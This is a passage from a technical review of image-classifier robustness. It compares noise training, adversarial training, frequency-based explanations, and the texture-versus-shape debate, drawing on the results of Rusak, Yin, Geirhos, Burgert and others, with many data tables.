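Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported the main counter-evidence in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, at a low learning rate on batches in which half the images were clean and half had Gaussian noise. They tried nine values of the noise's standard deviation σ. The best was about 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

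They also trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels. ImageNet-C's rules allow training on this noise. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities.

| Extra training | Gaussian noise (%) | Shot noise (%) | Impulse noise (%) | The 12 other distortions (%) | All 15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 27 | 24 | 42.3 | 39.2 |
| Speckle noise | 55 | 58 | 49 | 44.6 | 46.4 |
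| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 58 | 59 | 57 | 47.1 | 49.4 |
| Gaussian, the five ImageNet-C levels | 67 | 65 | 64 | 45.2 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial noise | 65 | 66 | 64 | 47.7 | 51.1 |

(The speckle network's 44.6% is calculated from its rounded scores on the separate distortions.)

Impulse noise is the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. Training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on impulse noise from 24% to 57%, almost as high as on Gaussian noise. Geirhos and colleagues did not find this kind of transfer. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

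The gain on the 12 distortions that aren't noise was smaller, at 4.8 percentage points, and uneven. Accuracy rose by about 11 points for frosted glass blur, 10 for pixelation and 9 for JPEG compression, but it didn't change for brightness or contrast, and it fell slightly for fog. Training on exactly the five noise levels in the benchmark gave the Gaussian-trained networks their best scores on noise, but it helped less with the other distortions.

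Rusak and colleagues then looked for the most harmful noise of a given size. They trained a small second network, the generator, to produce noise that raises the classifier's loss, while the classifier trained to resist it:

min over θ, max over φ, of the average of L( f(clip(x + δ); θ), y ), with ‖δ‖₂ = ε.

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights and φ for the generator's, L is the loss, δ is noise from the generator, and ε fixes its size. The generator works on each pixel separately, so it controls only how likely each amount of noise is and can't produce a pattern across the image. This makes adversarial noise training very different from ordinary adversarial training, which computes a separate pattern for each image.

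Half of the images in each batch were clean, 30% had noise from the current generator, and 20% had noise from earlier versions so that the classifier would not forget the earlier noise. The researchers also replaced the generator three times per pass through the data. Without the noise from earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%, slightly below that of plain Gaussian training. The full method beat plain Gaussian training by only 0.6 points on the 12 distortions that aren't noise, so most of its advantage was on noise.

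In another test, Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each image until the network made a mistake, then recorded the median size of that noise (its length as a vector).

| Network | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

The network trained on Gaussian noise tolerated uniform noise just as well. One likely reason is that each filter in the first layer of a ResNet-50 adds up 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weighted numbers. A sum of many independent random numbers is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of each number, so the filter's response to uniform noise resembles its response to Gaussian noise of the same strength. The distribution still matters in extreme cases, since adversarial noise fooled the Gaussian-trained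 network at less than half the size.

Ordinary adversarial training had the opposite effect. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, 10 points below the standard network. Much of that loss comes from poor accuracy in general, as the network classified only 60.5% of clean images correctly.

### What the two teams did differently

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used "vastly higher noise severities". The reduced contrast makes the difference in severity larger than it first appears, because the same noise does more damage to a fainter picture. The next table shows the standard deviation of the noise at a mid-grey pixel divided by the share of the original photograph's contrast that remains, accounting for the clipping of values below 0 or above 1.

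| Noise | Standard deviation | Contrast left (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C Gaussian, severity 1 (σ = 0.08) | 0.08 | 100 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet-C Gaussian, severity 5 (σ = 0.38) | 0.32 | 81 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian used in training (σ = 0.5) | 0.36 | 68 | 0.53 |
| Uniform, ±0.35, on a 30% contrast image | 0.20 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.35, on a 30% contrast image | 0.30 | 19.5 | 1.52 |

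By this measure, even the mildest salt-and-pepper noise in the 2018 study (p = 0.10, ratio 0.59) was harsher than the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The 2018 noise was also grey, so all three colour channels had the same errors. Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C differs between the channels, so a network can average some of it away.

Severity is probably a large part of the answer, but the training recipe mattered too. Rusak and colleagues compared their results with those of Ford and colleagues, who had earlier also trained a network, InceptionV3, on Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues started from random weights, added noise to every image and varied its strength from zero to σ = 0.4. Their network's accuracy on impulse noise rose by only 3 points, from 34.7% to 37.7%. With the same architecture and a fixed σ of 0.4, Rusak and colleagues' recipe raised accuracy by about 21 points, from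 38.5% to 59.4%.

Ford and colleagues' network also gained less than 4 points on Gaussian noise, the kind it had trained on, so it had little improvement to transfer to other kinds. The comparison can't show which part of the training recipe made the difference, although Rusak and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 from random weights worked less well than starting from a trained one.

Fine-tuning a pretrained network on distorted images doesn't always improve its accuracy. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) fine-tuned pretrained networks on small images with salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian noise, rotation or combinations of these. Across 69 sets of test images, this raised AlexNet's average accuracy but lowered ResNet-50's. They used only 500 training images at a time, so the shortage of data may explain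 the result better than the noise does.

Neither Geirhos and colleagues nor Rusak and colleagues ran the most direct test, which would have been to train on the 2018 images with the 2020 recipe. The 2018 result is good evidence that a network can learn to classify images with one kind of heavy noise and learn nothing useful about another. It is much weaker evidence that training on noise can't transfer in general, because the 2020 networks did transfer what they learned to other kinds of noise at the strengths used in ImageNet-C.

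### Held-out distortions in newer work

More recent experiments also keep some distortions out of training, but the difference between the training and test distortions is often smaller. *BIRD* (2025) describes a way to pass robustness from one network, the teacher, to another, the student. The teachers train on distortions from ImageNet-C's main set, applied to smaller images, and the students are tested on the four extra types. The teachers' training includes three distortions similar to speckle noise and several similar to Gaussian blur, so success on these two would show transfer within a family of distortions. Spatter and saturation are harder tests.

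Other researchers try to make the training images more varied instead of choosing the right noise. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on computer-generated images and on images repainted in different artistic styles. They report accuracies of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C, a small-image version of the benchmark. Neither score measures how well a network handles one kind of noise after training on another. They also found that the method combined well with some standard data augmentations but not with others.

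## Noise against fog: the role of spatial frequency

Training on Gaussian noise made Rusak and colleagues' network more accurate on most distortions, but its accuracy did not change on contrast and fell slightly on fog. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, had already found much larger drops in accuracy on both. They used CIFAR-10-C to compare ordinary training, training with added Gaussian noise, and adversarial training. The table gives the accuracies, which for shot noise and glass blur are averages over the five severities.

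| Training | Shot noise (%) | Glass blur (%) | Contrast, severity 5 (%) | Fog, severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3 | 51.1 | 85.7 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial | 82.8 | 80.2 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 19.4 | 38.0 |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so 19.4% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The ordinary network got 85.7% of the same images right, so most of them still contained enough information to identify the object.

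Training on noise had a similar effect on ImageNet. An InceptionV3 network's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on Gaussian noise but fell from 51.0% to 39.6% on the most severe fog. Ford and colleagues computed these distortions themselves. On ImageNet-C's saved JPEG files, accuracy on Gaussian noise rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest noise severity, the noise-trained network scored 57% on freshly computed images and 10% on the saved ones, although people can hardly see the difference between them.

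The small gain on impulse noise that Rusak and colleagues compared with their own was also measured on the saved files. On fresh images the gain was 28 points, so compression explains most of the weak result.

### Why the two kinds of training act alike

To explain why noise training and adversarial training both help with noise, Ford and colleagues treat the boundary between right and wrong answers as flat.

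Think of an image as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each number in the array, and let d be its distance from the boundary. Gaussian noise moves the point in a random direction, but only movement at right angles to the boundary can carry it across. That part of the movement is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The error rate μ is the chance that this number exceeds d:

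μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The noise has a length of about σ√n, which is 0.1 × 388 ≈ 39 for the 150,528 numbers in a ResNet-50 input. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of noisy copies and still fail on a change about 170 times smaller than the noise, if that change points straight at the boundary.

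If adversarial training doubles the distance d to the boundary, to 0.47, the error rate under the same noise falls from 1 in 100 to about 2 in a million. Conversely, if training on noisy images lowers the error rate, the boundary must have moved further away.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation by experiment. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused errors, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. For a photograph of a panda, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so the flat boundary is a rough approximation.

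On MNIST's handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations but scored 78.2% under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold, which cancels small changes but doesn't generally move the decision boundary farther from the images.

Even where the approximation holds, it covers only random noise and small perturbations. Fog and reduced contrast change an image systematically, and the formula does not explain why the same training should make them more harmful.

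### Images as sums of waves

Yin and colleagues looked for the reason in spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Their main tool is the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns. For example, a row of pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 equals a constant 0.5 plus a wave that alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 from one pixel to the next.

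For one colour channel X of height H and width W, the transform is

F(u, v) = Σ X(a, b) · exp(−2πi · (ua/W + vb/H)),

summed over every pixel, with a as its column, b as its row and i as the square root of −1. The size of F(u, v) gives the strength of the wave that has u cycles across the image and v cycles down it. The angle of this complex number, the phase, gives the position of the stripes. Low frequencies make up broad shading, and high frequencies make up fur, sharp edges and grain. The transform loses no information, and it lets researchers calculate how much of an image's energy (the sum of its squared values) lies at each frequency.

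To find a distortion's spectrum, Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 validation image from its distorted copy, took the Fourier transform of the difference, and averaged its magnitude across images. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, but photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise is high-frequency by comparison. Relative to a photograph's energy at each frequency, many blurs also mainly affect fine detail. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency.

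The result for contrast follows from arithmetic. Multiplying the contrast of an image X by a factor k below 1 changes it by (k − 1) · (X − mean), which is a faint negative of the image, so the change has a spectrum of the same shape as the photograph's, apart from the average brightness.

Researchers use the labels "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" inconsistently, especially for blur. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) puts blur in a medium-frequency group, while *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses Gaussian blur as its low-frequency example. *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) found that the change blur makes to an image shrinks exponentially as frequency rises, which may explain the inconsistency. Most of the change is low-frequency in absolute terms, even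 though blur removes a larger share of the fine detail.

### Testing one frequency at a time

A Fourier heat map shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a fixed strength to every test image:

X + r · ε · U,

where U is the wave pattern scaled to length 1, ε is the strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random for each colour channel. They measured the error rate, coloured the point (u, v) on the map accordingly, and repeated this for the other waves.

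The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Noise training and adversarial training both made it much more robust at higher frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. Noise training had the same effect on ImageNet. A single wave that changes each pixel value by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 could reduce ImageNet accuracy to below 30%. At one and a half times that strength, some waves reduced it to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures.

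In a second test, Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise to keep only some frequencies, then rescaled it to a fixed overall strength. With only the lowest frequencies left, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better. Since the strength was fixed, the frequencies must account for the reversal.

In another experiment, a fixed filter in front of the network directly controlled what it could use. A low-pass filter removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter removes broad shading. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities, and includes AutoAugment, a more varied kind of training.

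| Test images | Ordinary (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Adversarial (%) | Low-pass filter (%) | High-pass filter (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 94.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 | 88.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 78.3 |
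| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 85.6 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 62.3 | 70.7 |
| All distortions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 | 86.1 |

Like noise training and adversarial training, the low-pass filter raised accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast. This is probably the best evidence for the frequency account, because the filter only removes fine detail. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter instead raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, and lowered it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%.

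How much adversarial training reduces accuracy on contrast depends a lot on the ordinary network used for comparison. Adversarially trained networks averaged 77.0% in both studies, while the ordinary network averaged 82.3% in Yin and colleagues' study and 92.2% in Ford and colleagues'. The average drop was therefore about 5 points in the first study and 15 in the second.

To summarise the pattern, Yin and colleagues calculated how much of each distortion's energy is high-frequency:

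‖H(c(X) − X)‖² / ‖c(X) − X‖²,

where H is a high-pass filter that keeps 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image. Noise with equal energy at every frequency would score about 0.71. They plotted this share against the change in accuracy that each kind of training produced, then fitted a straight line. With noise training, adversarial training and the low-pass filter, accuracy tended to improve more as the high-frequency share rose.

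Each line is based on only about 15 distortions, several of which are similar kinds of noise. CIFAR-10 may also be an unusually favourable case. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), removing high frequencies had little effect on accuracy under distortion for most datasets, but it had a larger effect for CIFAR-10 and one other.

A network can shift its reliance between high and low frequencies because both contain useful cues. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers did well on barely visible fine detail, and others they trained on what look like simple blobs of colour still exceeded 30% accuracy. Noise in the training images makes fine detail less reliable, so the network learns to depend more on broad shading, which fog and contrast changes disrupt. Like noise, adversarial perturbations of an ordinary network are spread over all frequencies, so training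 on them plausibly has a similar effect.

### Noise with the same spectrum as fog

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency "fog noise" made accuracy on fog worse at every severity. Yin and colleagues created this noise by adding up all the wave patterns, each with a random strength drawn from a normal distribution. They matched the typical strength at each frequency to that of ImageNet-C-style fog.

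| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (%) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise (%) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The network trained on fog noise had become more robust to the individual low-frequency waves that make up fog, as its heat map showed, but it did worse on fog itself.

Fog and fog noise have matching average strengths at each frequency but look quite different. Fog covers a scene with a pale haze that lowers its contrast, whereas fog noise adds random light and dark patches. An average spectrum misses this difference because it leaves out how the waves line up with one another and with the image.

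Yin and colleagues suggest that networks find it harder to manage without low frequencies, because photographs have most of their energy there. A network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad shading. That would explain why training on fog noise doesn't help much, but it is less clear why such training does so much harm.

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned a network on images with a different low-frequency change, altered contrast. Accuracy improved on fog, frost, brightness and even some kinds of noise, but fell on blur. Clean accuracy did not change. Contrast changes and fog both wash out the whole picture, so this resemblance probably matters more than their shared frequency range.

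### Broader gains from AutoAugment

AutoAugment trains a network on a mixture of image transformations, chosen automatically to give the best accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, since both are test distortions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained a network with the rest. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 77.3% to 86.1%. Accuracy improved on every distortion except pixelation, and rose slightly on clean images.

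AutoAugment's advantage is larger by mCE, which Yin and colleagues calculated with their ordinary network as the reference, set at 100. AutoAugment scored 64, noise training 98 and adversarial training 108. Adversarial training scored worse than ordinary training despite its higher average accuracy because it loses accuracy on fog and brightness, which count heavily with this reference.

AutoAugment's gain on contrast, from 82.3% to 95.3%, may come partly from training on similar transformations. Yin and colleagues mention removing only the brightness and contrast operations, but AutoAugment's full set includes others that stretch or even out an image's range of brightness. The gains on impulse noise and Gaussian blur are harder to explain this way.

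Adding more distortions was less effective for fog. Yin and colleagues trained each network on all but one of the distortions they could apply, at the same severity as the test, then tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on fog rose by less than a point, to 90.6%, while AutoAugment reached 94.6%. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, but those networks had trained on other kinds of noise.

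On ImageNet, AutoAugment raised average accuracy on 12 distortions from 50.9% to 58.8%, only slightly more than noise training did (57.4%). Its variety of augmentations reduced the trade-off between noise and fog, but accuracy on zoom blur fell from 36.6% to 34.0%.

### Averaging two specialists

Saikia and colleagues accepted the trade-off and trained two networks with opposite strengths. They started with AugMix, another method that mixes image transformations, then trained the low-frequency specialist on contrast changes and the high-frequency specialist on Gaussian noise and blur. The final classifier averages the two networks' predictions.

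The high-frequency specialist also had an extra term in its loss, called total variation. For a grid of responses x from the first convolutional layer, this term is

Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|.

Penalising differences between neighbouring responses makes the network learn filters that respond less to grain. On its own, this penalty improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but lowered accuracy on clean ones.

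The next table shows results on 100 ImageNet categories with ResNet-18s. The error under distortion is a plain average, without division by AlexNet's error.

| The two networks | Clean error (%) | Error under distortion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both AugMix | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Both AugMix, plus noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| One with noise and blur, one with contrast | 11.4 | 28.4 |
| The same, with total variation in the first | 11.7 | 25.9 |

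Most of the improvement came from the extra training images. Dividing them between two specialist networks lowered the error by only 0.6 points compared with training both networks on all of them, and adding total variation lowered it by another 2.5 points. Saikia and colleagues did not report results for a pair of networks that were both trained on all the images with total variation, so it's hard to say how much specialisation contributes.

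On full ImageNet, the two specialists had an mCE of 47.9 and a clean error of 22.7%. An ordinary pair of ResNet-50s, both trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, had an mCE of 51.9 and a clean error of 24.0%. The comparison favors the specialists, because only they had the extra training on noise, blur and contrast, and Gaussian noise and contrast are among the 15 test distortions in ImageNet-C.

Saikia and colleagues also compared the same two pairs on real weather, after further training on clear-weather images. The test images were objects cut out of DAWN, a collection of road photographs taken in severe weather. The specialists' error was lower in fog (17.7% against 19.0%) and snow (10.6% against 13.5%), but almost the same in rain (10.6% against 10.8%).

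### Later tests of the frequency account

As with fog noise, robustness to single waves is a poor guide to robustness to some real distortions. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added random waves of all frequencies to AugMix. On CIFAR-10 images with a wave of length 2 added, the average error fell from 28% to 9%, and the error for the most harmful wave fell from 83% to 15%. The error on CIFAR-10-C fell much less, from 10.9% to 9.9%, and on CIFAR-100-C the method was less accurate than AugMix on contrast and impulse noise. If sensitivity to single waves explained most failures, this training should have helped with almost all distortions.

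The trade-off also appears in newer models. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes training DINOv2 on low-frequency image content first and adding fine detail later. Overall accuracy under distortion was almost the same as with longer ordinary training (46.6% against 46.8%), but the network became more robust to low-frequency distortions such as fog and contrast changes. Adding patches of Gaussian noise during training shifted robustness towards high-frequency distortions.

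A larger comparison found no general benefit from relying on low frequencies. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They measured how much of its clean accuracy each network kept when images contained only the lowest 10% to 40% of frequencies. The share kept had no meaningful correlation with robustness to ordinary distortions. Networks with some ability to use high frequencies tended to be more robust, but the benefit levelled off, and even the network best at using them correctly classified only about 9% of images from high frequencies alone.

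*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites this study as evidence that several explanations based on such biases do not hold. For frequency, that conclusion may be too strong. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged each network's accuracy over many distortions, and also included a set of naturally difficult photographs. A gain on noise and a loss on fog can cancel out in such an average, so their result is stronger evidence against low-frequency bias as a general remedy than against the frequency explanation of why noise and fog respond differently to training.

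Dependence on a narrow set of frequencies does not necessarily make a network fragile either. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough to identify a category. They tested random sets containing 60% of the spectrum by measuring the network's loss on images reduced to those frequencies, then repeated the process within the best sets. After six rounds, about 5% of the spectrum remained. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 94% of "window screen" images reduced in this way, but only 66% of the full images.

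Networks generally did better on categories with such shortcuts than on others when tested on clean images and ImageNet-C, but worse when tested on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most of the shortcuts correspond to textures, which ImageNet-C largely preserves and artistic renditions often change.

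## Texture against shape: which cues networks use

Wang and colleagues linked most frequency shortcuts to textures. An older and broader hypothesis holds that CNNs identify objects mainly by local texture, such as fur, feathers or brickwork, while people rely more on shape. This would help explain why people cope better with distorted images, since noise, rain and snow obscure a cat's fur long before they hide its outline.

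Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts as a texture but a single bottle doesn't. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its outline.

The hypothesis is that networks rely on texture and that this reliance makes them fragile. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

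### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by using black silhouettes and line drawings. Networks classified these much less accurately than people did. But such images look very different from the photographs used in training, so the networks may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another.

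The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in the 16 categories of the earlier noise study. All four test networks classified all of these images correctly. They then used a style-transfer program to combine objects with textures. The program adjusts an image's pixels until a CNN's responses to it resemble those to the object photograph, while the correlations between the CNN's filters resemble those for the texture picture. The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of categories, or 1,280 in total. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these images and conflicted in the other 1,200.

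Ten people classified the images by the same procedure as in the noise study, clicking on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The formula excludes answers that match neither cue. There were many of these because some of the images were hard for both people and networks.

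People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When the researchers gave ResNet-50 an image of a cat with elephant skin, its top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three.

Texture is also enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, which are ResNet-50s modified to use only small windows of the image and ignore how the windows fit together. The correct label was among the top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs with 9 × 9 pixel windows and 86.4% with 33 × 33 pixel windows, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When texture is enough, training puts little pressure on a network to learn other cues, as with the marked digits in Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment.

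### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict images. The texture often included colour and pieces of contour. It also covered the background, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. The icons people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

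A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports the objection about the background. When they cut texture pictures to the outline of an object and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was smaller. The objection about the icons seems weaker. Another ten people, told to ignore shape and answer by texture, still showed a substantial shape bias, although they used the same icons.

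Burgert and colleagues also object that a test with conflicting cues measures which cue a network prefers, which can differ from the cues it depends on. A network may favour texture when the cues disagree and still need shape when they agree, as they do in ordinary photographs. To measure dependence, the team suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left.

They used 800 photographs in 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They also tested 20 people, who chose from written names instead of icons. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.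 The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
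| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. The result for the 6 × 6 grid does rule out the simplest version of the texture hypothesis, in which a network merely collects patches of texture. Each piece was about 37 pixels wide, larger than the biggest BagNet window, so such a network should have lost little accuracy, but the ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy.

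The comparison between columns is less reliable because the four changes differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, bilateral filtering leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid leaves only about 18% of its shape. Shuffling also creates artificial seams, which may themselves cause errors.

Comparing observers within a column is safer, since they all classified the same images. With texture reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. This network depended on texture much more than people did, even if it depended still more on local shape. That claim is weaker than the original hypothesis but more relevant to distortion, because noise and blur damage cues rather than putting them in conflict.

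The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, yet the one with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy when the researchers disrupted local shape. This counts against the argument in *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) that the texture bias of feed-forward CNNs comes from their architecture and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. But some of the improvement may be superficial, since Burgert and colleagues point out that modern training can include augmentations that resemble their tests, such as cutting pieces out of the image.

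The cues a network uses also depend on the type of image it is trained on. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images, the networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

### When only the outline is left

A network can use the contours of an ear or a wheel without using the outline of the whole animal or car. This distinction goes back to *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), which tested networks on silhouettes filled with another object's texture and concluded that CNNs have access to relations between nearby edges but not to global shape. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) disrupted the arrangement of parts in animal silhouettes while preserving the local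 features, and found that the networks did not share people's sensitivity to the arrangement.

In the largest comparison of this kind, published in *iScience* in 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026), they altered 240 images. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third set showed many small copies of an object side by side, which preserved its inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks were consistently worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

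In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the animals and objects easily, but most of the networks failed. They labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail, which fit the pattern inside the outline.

The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* that networks trained on images with text had more human-like accuracy overall, but lost this advantage when the overall form was disrupted or was the only cue. This seems to conflict with the CLIP result in the table, where a network trained on images and captions almost matched people on shuffled photographs. The results may differ because each shuffled piece still contains texture and colour, which a silhouette lacks.

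Like Geirhos and colleagues' line drawings, silhouettes and crosses have the weakness of being very unlike training photographs. An outline also carries only part of an object's shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours, shading and shadows convey shape as well, and that many tests have left them out.

Still, people outperform most models on other kinds of images too. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* describes a test of 50 people and over a thousand models on objects broken into disconnected fragments. People remained highly accurate even when the edges were very fragmented, while most models performed close to chance.

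The evidence is therefore fairly strong that networks use the whole outline less than people do, and that many of them depend more on surface detail. But an experiment on crosses does not measure robustness to fog or noise. To measure that, researchers need to change which cues a network uses and then test it on distorted photographs.

### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues did this with Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a random painting. They used a faster style-transfer method, which changes the responses of a CNN's filters and then turns them back into an image. For each filter's grid of responses X to the photograph,

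X′ = σ′ · (X − μ)/σ + μ′,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of X, and μ′ and σ′ are the corresponding values for the painting. The layout of the responses survives, so the objects mostly keep their shapes, but the original texture no longer predicts the label.

Tests with BagNets confirm that stylising the images removed texture cues. BagNets with 9 × 9 windows, trained and tested on stylised images, reached a top-five accuracy of 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for a full ResNet-50. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the architecture can evidently learn to use shape when texture is useless.

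Robustness also improved, but not in a simple way. The table lists four ResNet-50s, and its last column shows how far each network's mCE exceeds the floor set by its clean error.

| Training images | Clean error (%) | mCE | mCE above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 23.9 | 76.7 | 46 |
| Stylised only | 39.8 | 77.3 | 26 |
| Stylised and ImageNet together | 25.4 | 69.3 | 36 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 23.3 | 73.8 | 44 |

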